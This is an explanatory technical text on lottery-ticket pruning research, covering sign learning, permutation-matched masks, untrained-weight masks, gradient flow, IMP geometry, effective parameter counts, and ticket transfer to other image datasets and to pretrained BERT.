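A positive $\beta$ keeps the weight moving as it passes through zero. Training gradually shrinks $\beta$, so the method, Sign-In, resets it to 1 at intervals.

Sign-In improved randomly pruned networks by about 0.3 to 1.6 points across three image datasets. It did much less for good masks with new weights. Accuracy with the AC/DC mask rose from 70.7% to 71.0%, still nearly 4 points below its accuracy with learned signs, and accuracy with the STR mask fell slightly. *Hyperbolic Aware Minimization* (2025) reports more sign flips and better accuracy than Sign-In, but the additional flips are not necessarily to the right signs.

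Such methods have a limit in the one-unit network. If $w$ starts negative, it has to pass through zero, where the gradients for both weights vanish. Gadhikar and colleagues proved that no smooth way of rewriting the weights avoids this. Extra inputs avoid the problem because they keep the unit responding while the sign changes. The proof covers only this network, but it gives one reason why connections could be necessary during training and unnecessary afterwards.

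More recent experiments support this. *AC/DC on a Budget* (Nittala, Gadhikar and colleagues, 2026) recorded when each weight in a final mask last changed sign. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 at 90% sparsity, most weights had their final sign by the end of the initial dense training, and later corrections happened mainly in the dense phases. *Sign Lock-In* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. A weight has to come close to zero before it can change sign, and a weight that hasn't come close early in training is unlikely to later.

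### Swapping hidden units

A mask may also fit new weights badly because it is tied to particular units, and a new network may use its units in a different order. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of 16 units has 16!, or about 21 trillion, equivalent orderings.

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Suppose networks A and B learn the same function from different random starts:

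| | Unit 1: input weights | Unit 1: output weight | Unit 2: input weights | Unit 2: output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (1.5, 0.1) | 2 | (0.2, 1.0) | −1 |
| Network B | (0.2, 1.0) | −1 | (1.5, 0.1) | 2 |

For the input (2, 1), A's units give 3.1 and 1.4, so its output is 2 × 3.1 − 1.4 = 4.8. B's units give the same two values in the opposite order, and its output is also 4.8.

Magnitude pruning removes A's two smallest input weights, 0.1 and 0.2. The mask keeps the first input for unit 1 and the second input for unit 2, and A's output changes only from 4.8 to 5.0. The same mask would remove B's two largest input weights, changing B's output to −0.2. If the mask's two units are swapped, B's output becomes 5.0, the same as A's.

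Averaging networks A and B also fails, even though they compute the same function. Halfway between them, each unit has input weights (0.85, 0.55) and output weight 0.5, which gives an output of 2.25. An error barrier between two networks may therefore exist only because their units are in a different order.

### Matching the units and moving the mask

Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, tested whether this kind of mismatch explains why masks do badly with new weights:

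1. Train two full networks, A and B, from different random weights.
2. Prune A repeatedly to get a mask $m^A$. (Each round continued from the trained weights instead of rewinding.)
3. Run the same training images through both full networks and find the ordering of A's units that makes their activations most similar to B's.
4. Apply that ordering to the mask.
5. Restore B's weights from epoch $k$, apply the reordered mask, and train.

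For step 3, let $Z_l^A$ and $Z_l^B$ be tables of activations in layer $l$, with a row for each unit and a column for each image. The method looks for the permutation matrix $\pi_l$ (a rearrangement of the rows) that solves

$$\pi_l = \arg\min_{\pi} \left\lVert Z_l^B - \pi Z_l^A \right\rVert = \arg\max_{\pi} \left\langle \pi,\; Z_l^B (Z_l^A)^{\top} \right\rangle_F .$$

The two forms agree because reordering rows doesn't change their overall norm, so the reordering that minimizes the distance also maximizes the similarity. The entries of $Z_l^B (Z_l^A)^{\top}$ measure how similar each unit of B is to each unit of A. The angle brackets denote the sum of the entries for the chosen pairs.

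In the two-unit example, the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1) give activations of (1.5, 0.1, 3.1) for A's first unit and (0.2, 1.0, 1.4) for its second. Keeping the units in order gives a total similarity of 4.74 + 4.74 = 9.48. Swapping them gives 3.00 + 11.87 = 14.87, so the method swaps them. It has to choose the pairs together, because B's first unit is more similar to A's first unit (4.74) than to its true counterpart, A's second (3.00). The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the set of pairs with the highest total similarity.

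The mask for layer $l$ then becomes $\pi_l\, m_l^A\, \pi_{l-1}^{\top}$. This reorders the mask's rows to follow the layer's own units and its columns to follow the previous layer's units.

Adnan and colleagues match the layers one at a time, because finding the best ordering for all of them together is computationally intractable. The matching is therefore exact for a single layer but only approximate for a deep network. Other methods compare weights instead of activations, and *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) describes an extension to transformers, where attention heads can also be reordered.

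### How much accuracy reordering recovers

Adnan and colleagues compared the reordered mask with the original mask applied to A's own weights from epoch $k$, and with the original mask applied to B's weights, which is the naive way to reuse it. Full training lasted 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 80 on ImageNet.

| Network and dataset | Sparsity | Restart epoch | A's weights, original mask | B's weights, original mask | B's weights, reordered mask |
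|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 0 | 89.5% | 88.5% | 88.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 50 | 91.4% | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 0 | 89.3% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 50 | 91.1% | 89.8% | 91.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 90% | 25 | 70.7% | 64.8% | 66.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 95% | 25 | 68.1% | 60.8% | 62.8% |

Reordering made almost no difference from epoch 0. From epoch 50, it recovered nearly all the lost accuracy on VGG-11 and about a third of it on ResNet-20. On ImageNet, it recovered about a quarter. Adnan and colleagues suggest that matching was less accurate there because they used only a small part of the training images to do it.

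Matching the accuracy of A's masked network is also easier than matching that of the full network. The full ResNet-20 reached 92.8%, while B with the reordered mask was still 3 points lower and A's masked network was more than a point lower.

Wider networks did better. Multiplying the number of channels in every layer of ResNet-20 gave these results on CIFAR-10, at 97% sparsity with a restart at epoch 50:

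| Width | A's weights, original mask | B's weights, original mask | B's weights, reordered mask | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 89.0% | 85.3% | 86.4% | 30% |
| ×4 | 95.0% | 92.3% | 94.1% | 66% |
| ×8 | 95.8% | 94.2% | 95.6% | 86% |
| ×16 | 96.1% | 95.1% | 95.9% | 78% |

Some of this comes from having more weights. The number of weights grows with the square of the width, so even at 97% sparsity the widest network has nearly eight times as many weights as an unpruned ordinary ResNet-20. At that width, even the naive network loses only a point. But as width increases, reordering also recovers a larger share of the gap, and the error barriers between the matched full networks fall. Both suggest that matching itself works better in wide networks.

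The method saves no computation, because it requires training a second full network. Adnan and colleagues tried matching A with a version of B from as early as epoch 5, restarting at epoch 20. For the ordinary ResNet-20 at 90% sparsity, this gave 89.2% accuracy, compared with 89.5% when matching with a fully trained B and 88.8% without reordering. At 95% sparsity, matching at epoch 5 gave almost no benefit. Pruning B directly would be a better way to get a sparse version of it, but the experiment is meant to explain why masks fail to transfer.

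Reordering masks could be useful for building ensembles because the resulting networks make different mistakes. Five ResNet-20 networks with reordered masks averaged only 89.4% accuracy individually but reached 91.8% when their predictions were combined. Five networks trained from A's mask and A's weights learned nearly the same function, so combining their predictions raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.4%. Combining five separately pruned networks gave the highest accuracy, 93.3%.

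### A shared region of low error

Paul and colleagues had found that an error barrier could separate the sparsest solutions from the full network, even when there was none between solutions from successive rounds. Adnan and colleagues attribute that barrier to *variance collapse*, a side effect of mixing weights.

When two networks' weights are averaged, each unit's activation is roughly the average of two activations that don't rise and fall exactly together. If both have variance $\sigma^2$ and their correlation is $\rho$, the average has variance

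$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

With $\rho = 0.6$, the standard deviation falls by about 11%. If it fell by the same proportion in each of ten layers, about a third of the original standard deviation would remain. The mixed network could then perform badly even if both networks detect the same features.

A method called REPAIR corrects this by rescaling the mixed network's units. With that correction, the barrier between the full network and its pruned solutions stayed small at every round up to 90% sparsity. In a ResNet-20 four times the usual width, the solution from B's weights and the reordered mask also lay in the same region as A's solutions, after the researchers accounted for the order of the units.

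This supports the idea that a mask leads training back to a particular solution, and that reordering lets another network reach an equivalent one. But the connection is weaker than the stability test requires, because REPAIR changes the mixed networks before their error is measured. The result therefore doesn't show that error is low along the plain straight line.

### An untrainable structure or a misaligned one

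Reordering a mask renames the units without changing the architecture, and new random weights have no preferred order before training. A mask and any fixed reordering of it must therefore perform equally well from step 0 when averaged over many random draws. The naive test already averages over good and bad alignments, so its failure shows that typical untrained weights don't suit the mask.

Alignment can help only if the ordering depends on the particular new weights, as it does in step 3 of the matching procedure. The results at epoch 0 suggest that this dependence isn't enough when the weights are untrained, probably because the order of B's units isn't settled yet. SGD noise may then lead the sparse B to assign its units differently from the full B that supplied the ordering.

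Later restarts give much better evidence of misalignment. Moving the restart from epoch 0 to epoch 50 of B's training improved the naive ResNet-20 by only 0.5 points, but improved the reordered one by 1.3. On VGG-11, the gains were 0.6 and 1.7 points. B's early training evidently gives its units roles that a mask in the wrong order doesn't fit. If a mask fails on another network whose weights were restored from a later step, experimenters should therefore try reordering it before concluding that the structure is at fault.

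The sign experiments show that structures which fail with ordinary new weights can still learn from weights with untrained sizes. They may succeed without reordering because the signs help to assign the roles. In the two-unit example, a positive output weight for unit 1 and a negative one for unit 2 would push B towards A's arrangement. So a failed reinitialisation rarely proves that a structure is untrainable. But a mask that succeeds only with learned signs, or with an ordering taken from a second trained network, still hasn't passed as an architecture in its own right, because part of its starting point came from training the full network.

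## What the mask carries over from the first training

A winning ticket starts from untrained weights, but its mask comes from a network that has already learned the task. Retraining could find a new solution in the smaller network, or it could mostly lead back to the one the mask came from. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these possibilities, so researchers have examined what masking does to the weights before retraining and where the weights end up afterwards.

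### Freezing the removed weights at zero

Pruning sets a weight to zero and also stops it from training. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues separated the two effects by running IMP on Lenet, Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6 with the removed weights frozen at their initial values instead of at zero. The networks did significantly better with zeros, except perhaps at very high sparsity, so the values of the removed weights do affect performance.

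This fits the earlier explanation that good masks zero the weights training was already moving towards zero. In the ten-weight example, training took weight 2 from −0.31 to −0.04, so setting it to zero moves it in the same direction and almost the same distance. Weight 6 grew from 0.02 to 0.07, so setting it to zero moves it slightly in the wrong direction. Across all ten weights, the distance between the initial and trained values is 0.73. Applying the mask to the initial weights reduces this to 0.69 without any gradient descent.

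Zhou and colleagues checked this explanation by freezing removed weights at zero if they had shrunk during training and at their initial values if they had grown. These networks matched ordinary tickets at low sparsity and beat them at high sparsity. Accuracy rose further when the surviving weights that had shrunk also started from zero.

In two controls, zeroing the same number of removed weights at random did worse, and zeroing the ones that had grown did worse still. The benefit therefore depends on which weights are set to zero, and that information comes from the first training run. So even at $k = 0$, where the surviving weights have their untrained values, a ticket's zeros partly reflect training.

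### Masks on untrained weights

If applying a mask partly trains a network, the masked network should beat random guessing before any retraining. On MNIST, where guessing gives 10%, Zhou and colleagues got nearly 40% from an untrained LeNet with an ordinary magnitude mask. A mask that favoured weights that were large after training and had kept their initial signs raised this to about 80%. Replacing each surviving weight with a constant of the same sign gave 86% on MNIST and up to 41% on CIFAR-10.

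Those masks came from trained weights. Zhou and colleagues also learned masks directly, by freezing the random weights and using gradient descent to adjust each weight's probability of staying in the network. The table gives the best result across all sparsities. In the learned-mask column, the weights are signed constants, scaled up to compensate for the removed weights.

| Network | Mask from trained weights, initial values | Mask from trained weights, signed constants | Learned mask | Ordinary training |
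|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet (MNIST) | 79.3% | 86.3% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Conv-2 (CIFAR-10) | 22.3% | 37.4% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Conv-4 (CIFAR-10) | 23.7% | 39.7% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| Conv-6 (CIFAR-10) | 24.0% | 41.0% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

Learning only the mask comes within about three points of learning the weights, so a mask can encode nearly a whole solution. Mathematicians have proved that large enough random networks contain subnetworks, called *strong lottery tickets*, that are accurate without any training. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) extends this theory to the attention layers of transformers.

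The proofs don't provide a practical way to find the masks. A recent method comes from Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*. It multiplies each frozen weight by a gate

$$z = \max(0, \min(1, \mu + \varepsilon)),$$

where $\mu$ is trainable and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The gate has a useful gradient whenever it lies between 0 and 1. It is open, meaning above zero, with probability $\Phi(\mu/0.5)$, which is 84% at the starting value of $\mu = 0.5$. The training loss includes a penalty on the sum of these probabilities, which pushes gates to close. At the end, the method removes the noise and keeps the weights with $\mu > 0$.

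| Network | Dataset | Sparsity | Accuracy with untrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet | MNIST | 45% | 96% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 83.1% |
| Wide-ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 88% |
| ViT-base | CIFAR-10 | 90% | 76% |
| Swin-T (a vision transformer) | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 80% |

Edge-popup, an older method that learns a score for each frozen weight, also reached 88% on Wide-ResNet-50, but at only 50% sparsity. Tsayag and Lindenbaum call the loss of accuracy minimal, which understates it. A fully trained Swin-T reaches 87.3%, and Liu and colleagues' trained ResNet-50 reached 93.5% on CIFAR-10. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues' learned mask had already reached 97.8% on MNIST with the original random weights.

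Accuracy before training is also a poor guide to how well a mask will train. *Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) applied several kinds of mask to untrained networks for FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures in ten classes. At 90% sparsity, IMP masks gave 64.2% accuracy. Random masks gave 8.9%, SNIP 9.5% and GraSP 11.3%, yet all three trained well once the weights could change. Conversely, Arora and Teuscher note that masks from edge-popup gain little from further training. High untrained accuracy therefore shows that a mask contains part of a solution, not that its structure is easy to train.

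### Tickets that relearn the pruned network

In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (2022), Evci, Ioannou and colleagues first asked whether tickets train well because they have stronger gradients. They measured *gradient flow*, the squared length of the gradient, $\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2$. Multiplied by the learning rate, it approximates how much one training step will lower the loss.

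Sparse networks with new random weights often had very little gradient flow at the start. The usual initialisation sets the variance of a unit's incoming weights by the number of inputs the unit has in the full network. If a unit has lost 95 of its 100 inputs, the variance of its summed input is only a twentieth of what it should be, and the signal fades over several layers. Evci and colleagues corrected this by setting the variance of each unit's incoming weights to 2 divided by its number of surviving inputs.

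On LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for MNIST, this raised accuracy from 11.4% to 90.0% at 98% sparsity. On VGG-16 at 80% sparsity, it raised ImageNet accuracy from 51.8% to 62.5%. It did not raise accuracy on ResNet-50, which has normalisation layers and residual connections.

When a pruned network is randomly reinitialised, new weights drawn at the full network's scale can make the signal too weak for training to succeed, even if the structure could learn. For networks without normalisation layers, experimenters should also try weights scaled to the number of inputs each unit has left before concluding that a mask needs its original weights.

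Tickets turned out to have poor gradient flow too, both at the start and early in training, but they still trained well. Evci and colleagues therefore compared them with the pruned network that had supplied the mask. They had made that network by pruning gradually during training, without IMP's repeated restarts. LeNet-5 was 95% sparse, with tickets restarting from $k = 0$. ResNet-50 was 80% sparse, with tickets restarting from early in training. They trained five tickets for each network and five copies of the same mask with new weights:

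| Measure | LeNet-5, ticket | LeNet-5, new weights | ResNet-50, ticket | ResNet-50, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from pruned network before training | 13.6 | 17.5 | 147.1 | 200.4 |
| Distance from pruned network after training | 8.0 | 25.6 | 39.4 | 216.0 |
| Test images labelled differently from pruned network | 0.9% | 2.8% | 9.4% | 20.3% |
| Accuracy | 98.5% | 97.2% | 75.7% | 71.2% |
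| Gain from combining five networks' predictions | 0.1 points | 1.2 points | 0.5 points | 2.9 points |

As expected, tickets start closer to the pruned network than copies with new weights do, since the pruned network was trained from the same initial weights as the tickets. Training then moved the tickets closer to the pruned network and the copies further away. There was no loss barrier on the straight line between a trained ticket and the pruned network, but there was one for the copies.

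To check whether the tickets' predictions agreed with the pruned network's only because both were accurate, Evci and colleagues separately pruned other networks to about the same accuracy. These networks labelled 2.0% of MNIST images and 16.2% of ImageNet images differently from the first pruned network. The tickets differed from it less often, so similar accuracy alone doesn't explain their agreement. On MNIST, they labelled 0.9% of images differently, close to the 0.8% that resulted from continuing to train the pruned network.

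Evci and colleagues conclude that tickets relearn a solution "almost identical" to the pruned network's. That description fits LeNet-5 but is too strong for ResNet-50, whose tickets disagreed with the pruned network on nearly one image in ten. Still, on both networks, a successful ticket is weak evidence about how the same structure would learn from other starting weights. Adnan and colleagues reordered the mask to suit a second network and found evidence of a shared low-error region, which suggests that even a transferred mask may lead to an equivalent of the old solution.

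### How far the ticket's weights travel

Frankle and Carbin found that a ticket's weights move further than the other weights while the full network trains. On Lenet, the ticket's weights mostly moved away from zero.

This is consistent with Evci and colleagues' result because the two papers made different comparisons. Frankle and Carbin compared surviving connections with pruned ones within one training run. Evci and colleagues compared two sets of starting values for the same surviving connections. A ticket's starting values can be far from the pruned network's weights and still be closer to them than a new random draw would be.

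Frankle and Carbin offer two explanations for the larger movements. Winning tickets may be a natural part of how networks train, or magnitude pruning may select weights that grew. The second explanation doesn't require tickets to have any special property, because a weight that ends up large either started large or moved a long way. The larger movements therefore don't show that the surviving connections form an especially trainable structure.

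### A chain of connected solutions

Evci and colleagues compared networks of the same sparsity. Paul and colleagues followed iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) from one sparsity to the next and gave a geometric explanation for why no error barrier separates its successive matching solutions at higher sparsities.

If each weight is a coordinate, a mask confines the network to a flat slice through the space of all possible weights. In the four-weight example, the mask (1, 0, 0, 1) leaves a plane in which the second and third coordinates are always zero. Each trained solution is surrounded by a region of similarly low error that can be reached from the solution in a straight line. IMP can find another matching network if the next, smaller slice still cuts through that region.

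In the early rounds, removing the smallest weights leaves the network inside the region even before retraining. In later rounds, pruning moves the network outside the region, and retraining brings it back. At the sparsity where IMP stops working, the network is still outside the region after retraining.

Retraining starts from the rewound weights, which are far from the finished solution. To learn how training gets back there, Paul and colleagues measured how far each new mask shifts the rewound weights, then shifted them by the same distance in a random direction. Whenever iterative magnitude pruning could find a matching network, the randomly shifted networks also trained to solutions connected to the previous one. So if the weights are rewound to a late enough point, training returns to the same region even after a sizeable shift, and the mask only has to keep part of that region reachable.

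The same picture explains why IMP needs many rounds. Let $R$ be the distance that pruning moves the trained weights, and let $r_i$ be how far the network can move in direction $i$ before its error rises too much. Directions in which the error surface is flat have a large $r_i$. Paul and colleagues use a theory of random slices, which can be rearranged to give the largest fraction $f$ of the $n$ surviving weights that one round can remove:

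$$f < \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{r_i^2}{R^2 + r_i^2}.$$

Suppose 60% of directions are flat, with $r_i = 2$, and the rest are steep, with $r_i = 0.2$. If pruning moves the weights by $R = 1$, one round can remove up to about 50% of them. If $R = 2$, the limit is 30%. Removing more weights increases $R$, which lowers the limit. The surface also becomes steeper as the network gets sparser.

The formula predicted the limits of random pruning well. Magnitude pruning could remove slightly more weights because small weights tend to lie in flat directions. Paul and colleagues adjusted the fraction of weights pruned in each round to stay within the region, and reached the same sparsity on CIFAR-100 in 7 rounds instead of 11.

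On this account, an IMP mask defines a slice of weight space that passes near one solution, so it may not work with new initial weights. A loss barrier can still separate the sparsest solutions from the full network's, so training the sparsest ticket leads back to the previous pruning round's solution, and only indirectly to the full network's.

### Counting the mask as part of what the network learned

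A ticket with 5% of the original weights may have learned more than 5% as many numbers, because the first training run also chose where those weights go. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, turn this into an *effective parameter count*. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it is

$$p_{\text{eff}} \approx \|m\|_0 + I(m; \mathcal{D}).$$

The first term is the number of weights kept. The second is the *mutual information* between the mask and the training data $\mathcal{D}$, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero for a random mask but could be large for a mask from IMP.

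The number of possible masks limits how much information a mask can carry over from the first training. For a million weights at 5% density, specifying which 50,000 survive takes about 286,000 bits, or nearly six bits per surviving weight. At 1% density, it takes about 81,000 bits for 10,000 weights, or about eight bits each. The mask of a sparser network can therefore carry more information per surviving weight.

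Kumar and colleagues use this count to extend a theorem about noisy data. Suppose a network fits its training examples more closely than the noise in their labels should allow. It must then have matched some of the noise. In data with many dimensions, a smooth function chosen without looking at the labels is very unlikely to do that, so the network must contain information about the data. That information can be in the weights or in the mask, and $p_{\text{eff}}$ limits the total. With $n$ training examples of $q$ dimensions each, the network's steepness (the most its output can change for a given change in input) must be at least roughly proportional to

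$$\sqrt{\frac{nq}{p_{\text{eff}}}}.$$

Reducing $p_{\text{eff}}$ to a quarter therefore doubles the minimum steepness. Kumar and colleagues argue that methods such as SNIP do worse than IMP because they choose masks that contain little information about the data, which leaves the network with a small $p_{\text{eff}}$. Trying every possible mask and keeping the one that performs best on the data wouldn't avoid the need for this information, because that choice puts information about the data into the mask.

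The theorem does not prove that IMP masks contain much information, and Kumar and colleagues don't measure that information in networks of practical size. They use two indirect tests instead. At the same sparsity, IMP masks let networks memorise more of a noisy training set than masks chosen before training do. In a separate experiment, a network's correlation with label noise rose during each round of IMP training and fell after each pruning step. Both results fit the theory, but better layer densities could also help a network memorise.

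The theorem also gives a minimum steepness, not a maximum accuracy, and applies only to networks that fit some of the noise. Kumar and colleagues note that it doesn't cover language models that see each training example once. The argument is a plausible but unproven explanation for why good masks are hard to find before training. It better supports the conclusion that a ticket's weight count can understate how much the first training run contributed.

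### Reading the features in a small network

In the small Boolean networks that Bebchuk and Shavit studied, we can see what a mask has preserved. Each network's formula is true if at least one of several clauses is true, and each clause requires four particular inputs to be on. The inputs pass through an embedding matrix $C_0$, then a hidden layer with weights $W_1$. The product $C_1 = W_1 C_0$ shows how each hidden unit responds to each input.

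For each unit and clause, four entries of $C_1$ show what the unit detects. If all four are positive, the unit responds most when the whole clause is true, which is useful if the unit counts towards a "true" answer. Units that count against a "true" answer tend to learn one positive entry and three negative ones, so they respond when one input is on without the others. Bebchuk and Shavit count these patterns and measure how many signs are wrong in an early version.

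To separate the effect of the mask from that of size, they gave a narrow dense layer and several sparse layers of twice the width the same number of first-layer weights. One sparse layer had a random mask. The tickets' masks came from a trained wide network, using a score that estimates the damage from removing each weight. The results average five seeds and three kinds of embedding:

| First layer | Weights | Accuracy | Useful patterns after training | Share of those already within one sign at the start |
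|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 units, dense | 256 | 0.707 | 46.3 | 60.9% |
| 32 units, random mask | 256 | 0.736 | 97.8 | 54.6% |
| 32 units, ticket from initialisation | 256 | 0.767 | 106.9 | 69.3% |
| 32 units, ticket from epoch 10 | 256 | 0.769 | 104.5 | 78.9% |
| 32 units, dense | 512 | 0.771 | 105.5 | 59.4% |

Spreading the same weights over more units doubled the number of patterns, even with a random mask. The ticket formed only about nine more patterns than the random mask, but its accuracy was three points higher. Before training, both had near-patterns at almost the same share of positions (37.1% for the ticket and 37.0% for the random mask), but the ticket had more of them where the full network eventually formed a pattern. At those positions, 66.6% of the ticket's starting patterns were within one sign, compared with 45.6% for the random mask.

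The mask itself creates some of these near-patterns. Each entry of $C_1$ is a sum over many weights, so removing some of them can change its sign. In one run, a mask that kept a quarter of the first-layer weights gave the initial network an accuracy of 0.856 before any sparse training. Training raised that to 0.963, compared with 0.978 for the full network. Zhou and colleagues saw the same effect on MNIST, but here the features behind it are visible.

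After retraining, many of the full network's features that were missing from their original units appeared on different ones. The ticket therefore relearned much of the same computation but arranged it somewhat differently across its units.

Bebchuk and Shavit also gave the masks new random weights. The masks from the trained network lost part of their advantage, while masks chosen by inspecting the new network's own early patterns became more competitive. Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that the ticket in these networks is the combination of a mask and the starting state it produces, rather than the mask alone.

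### When the mask counts as an architecture

A mask can count as an architecture even though it carries information from training. Engineers also choose layer widths by trying them on data, and the result is still an architecture because it works with new random weights. Whether a mask qualifies depends on how much of its information remains useful without the original weights.

The controls with new weights and shuffled masks give a rough measure of how much the mask carries over from the first training. At 5% density, specifying a mask for VGG-16's 14.7 million weights can take about 4.2 million bits, while specifying its layer densities takes only a few hundred. If the densities alone are enough for the network to train well, almost all of the mask's information is unnecessary. But if the mask works only with its original weights, many of its bits are specific to one training run, and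 the mask is better described as part of a partly trained network.

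## Running the test on new tasks and on pretrained language models

Most of the experiments so far tested each mask on the same task used to find it. The repeated training that IMP requires would be easier to justify if one mask worked on several tasks. A similar question arises with pretrained language models, because many users adapt the same trained weights to different purposes.

### Moving tickets between image datasets

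Morcos and colleagues tested this in 2019 with VGG-19 and ResNet-50. They used Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet, SVHN (house numbers) and Places365 (photographs of scenes). To move a ticket from a *source* dataset to a *target* dataset:

1. Run IMP on the source, removing 20% of the remaining weights across all layers in each round. Thirty rounds leave a density of about 0.1%.
2. Rewind the surviving weights to the end of epoch 1, or epoch 3 if the source is ImageNet or Places365.
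3. Give the network a new random output layer, since the datasets have different numbers of classes.
4. Train the network on the target. For comparison, train a *random ticket* there too, with new random weights and the same number of connections in random positions.

They repeated each comparison with six random seeds. As a first check, they split CIFAR-10 into two halves and moved tickets from one half to the other. VGG-19 tickets transferred well. ResNet-50 tickets beat random tickets at very high sparsity but did worse at low sparsity, even on the half that produced them.

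When tickets were transferred between datasets, those from ImageNet and Places365 performed nearly as well as the target's own tickets on all six targets. Tickets from small datasets transferred less well, but the number of images was not the only reason. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 50,000 training images, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, and its tickets transferred better.

Transferred tickets had an advantage on Fashion-MNIST. A lightly pruned VGG-19 overfitted badly there with tickets found on Fashion-MNIST itself, but not with tickets from other datasets at the same densities. More often, a transferred ticket was slightly less accurate than one found on the target dataset.

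VGG-19 tickets also transferred between the optimisers Adam and SGD with momentum. At low sparsity, however, tickets made with SGD did worse than random tickets when trained with Adam.

Morcos and colleagues conclude that tickets from large datasets contain something useful for learning about images in general. Because the experiment transfers the mask and weights together, it can't show whether the benefit comes from the mask, the weights or both.

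The weights are a plausible explanation because they have already been trained on the source dataset. With batches of 512 images, one epoch on CIFAR-10 takes about 98 steps, while three epochs on ImageNet take about 7,500. An ImageNet ticket's weights have therefore had far more training, on far more varied images. The weights of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tickets have trained for the same number of steps, but on different labels.

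An experimenter could separate the effect of the ImageNet mask from that of the ImageNet weights by applying the mask to weights from early training on the target task. If the ticket kept its advantage, the advantage would come from the mask. A stricter test would train the network with the transferred mask from new random weights. Of the two tests, only this one could show that the structure suits both tasks without any pretraining.

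### Tickets in a pretrained BERT

BERT is a language model that learns by filling in hidden words in a text, a task called *masked language modelling*. (This masking is unrelated to the pruning mask.) After this *pretraining*, a user adds a small output layer and trains the model briefly on a particular task.

Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, ran IMP on that second stage, using a version of BERT with 110 million weights. Each round removed 10% of the remaining weights and reset the others to their pretrained values instead of a random initialisation. A mask passed if the full model's score was within one standard deviation of the masked model's.

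The table gives the lowest density that passed on each task. Most scores are percentages of correct answers. The scores for STS-B and CoLA are correlations, and the score for SQuAD measures overlap with the correct answer; these three are multiplied by 100.

| Task | Density | Full BERT | IMP mask, pretrained weights | Random mask, pretrained weights | IMP mask, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
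| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 30% | 82.4 | 82.6 | 67.5 | 61.0 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 10% | 90.2 | 90.0 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| STS-B (similar sentences) | 50% | 88.4 | 88.2 | 21.0 | 9.2 |
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 10% | 54.9 | 54.9 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 30% | 89.1 | 88.9 | 61.9 | 60.5 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 50% | 85.2 | 84.9 | 69.6 | 68.4 |
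| RTE (implication, few examples) | 40% | 66.2 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.5 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 40% | 92.1 | 91.9 | 83.1 | 80.2 |
| CoLA (grammatical sentences) | 50% | 54.5 | 53.8 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 60% | 88.1 | 87.7 | 31.8 | 18.6 |
| Masked language modelling | 30% | 63.5 | 63.2 | 32.3 | 14.4 |

The WNLI result means little, because always giving the most common answer scores 56%, slightly more than full BERT. On the other tasks, both the choice of connections and the pretrained weights clearly mattered. Chen and colleagues also shuffled the pretrained weights within each layer. The shuffled weights usually scored higher than new random weights (70.1 against 61.0 on MNLI) but still far below the ticket.

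Rewinding to a point during task training, instead of to the pretrained weights, did not notably improve performance. On RTE, which has only about 2,500 training examples, it lowered the score by roughly four points, though results on that task vary a lot between runs.

### Why the pass means less

The masked BERT does not learn language from scratch. By the time the mask is in place, the full network has already done most of the learning:

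$$\theta_{\text{random}} \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{pretraining, all weights}\ }\; \theta_{\text{pre}} \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{apply mask}\ }\; m \odot \theta_{\text{pre}} \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{task training}\ }\; \text{final network}$$

Chen and colleagues report a million steps of pretraining, followed by about 37,000 steps of training on MNLI or only 234 on RTE. They define the pretrained weights as $\theta_0$, so they call a mask that passes the test a winning ticket. *BnBERT-iPET* (2026) still uses this definition for a Bengali language model. Under the original hypothesis, however, these networks are matching subnetworks with a very late restart.

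This also explains why BERT seemed not to need the usual rewinding. In language models that started from random weights, earlier researchers had found matching subnetworks only after some training. BERT's pretraining provides that early training, and much more of it than the few hundred steps ResNet-20 needed.

The controls with new weights are hard to interpret for the same reason. On MRPC, RTE and CoLA, the reinitialised network did about as well as always giving the most common answer, but a full BERT with new random weights would presumably do badly too, since it would have to learn language from a few thousand examples. Even in the masked-language-modelling row, the new weights were trained for only 10,000 steps, compared with a million for the original. A fair test of the structure would pretrain the masked network for as long as the full one.

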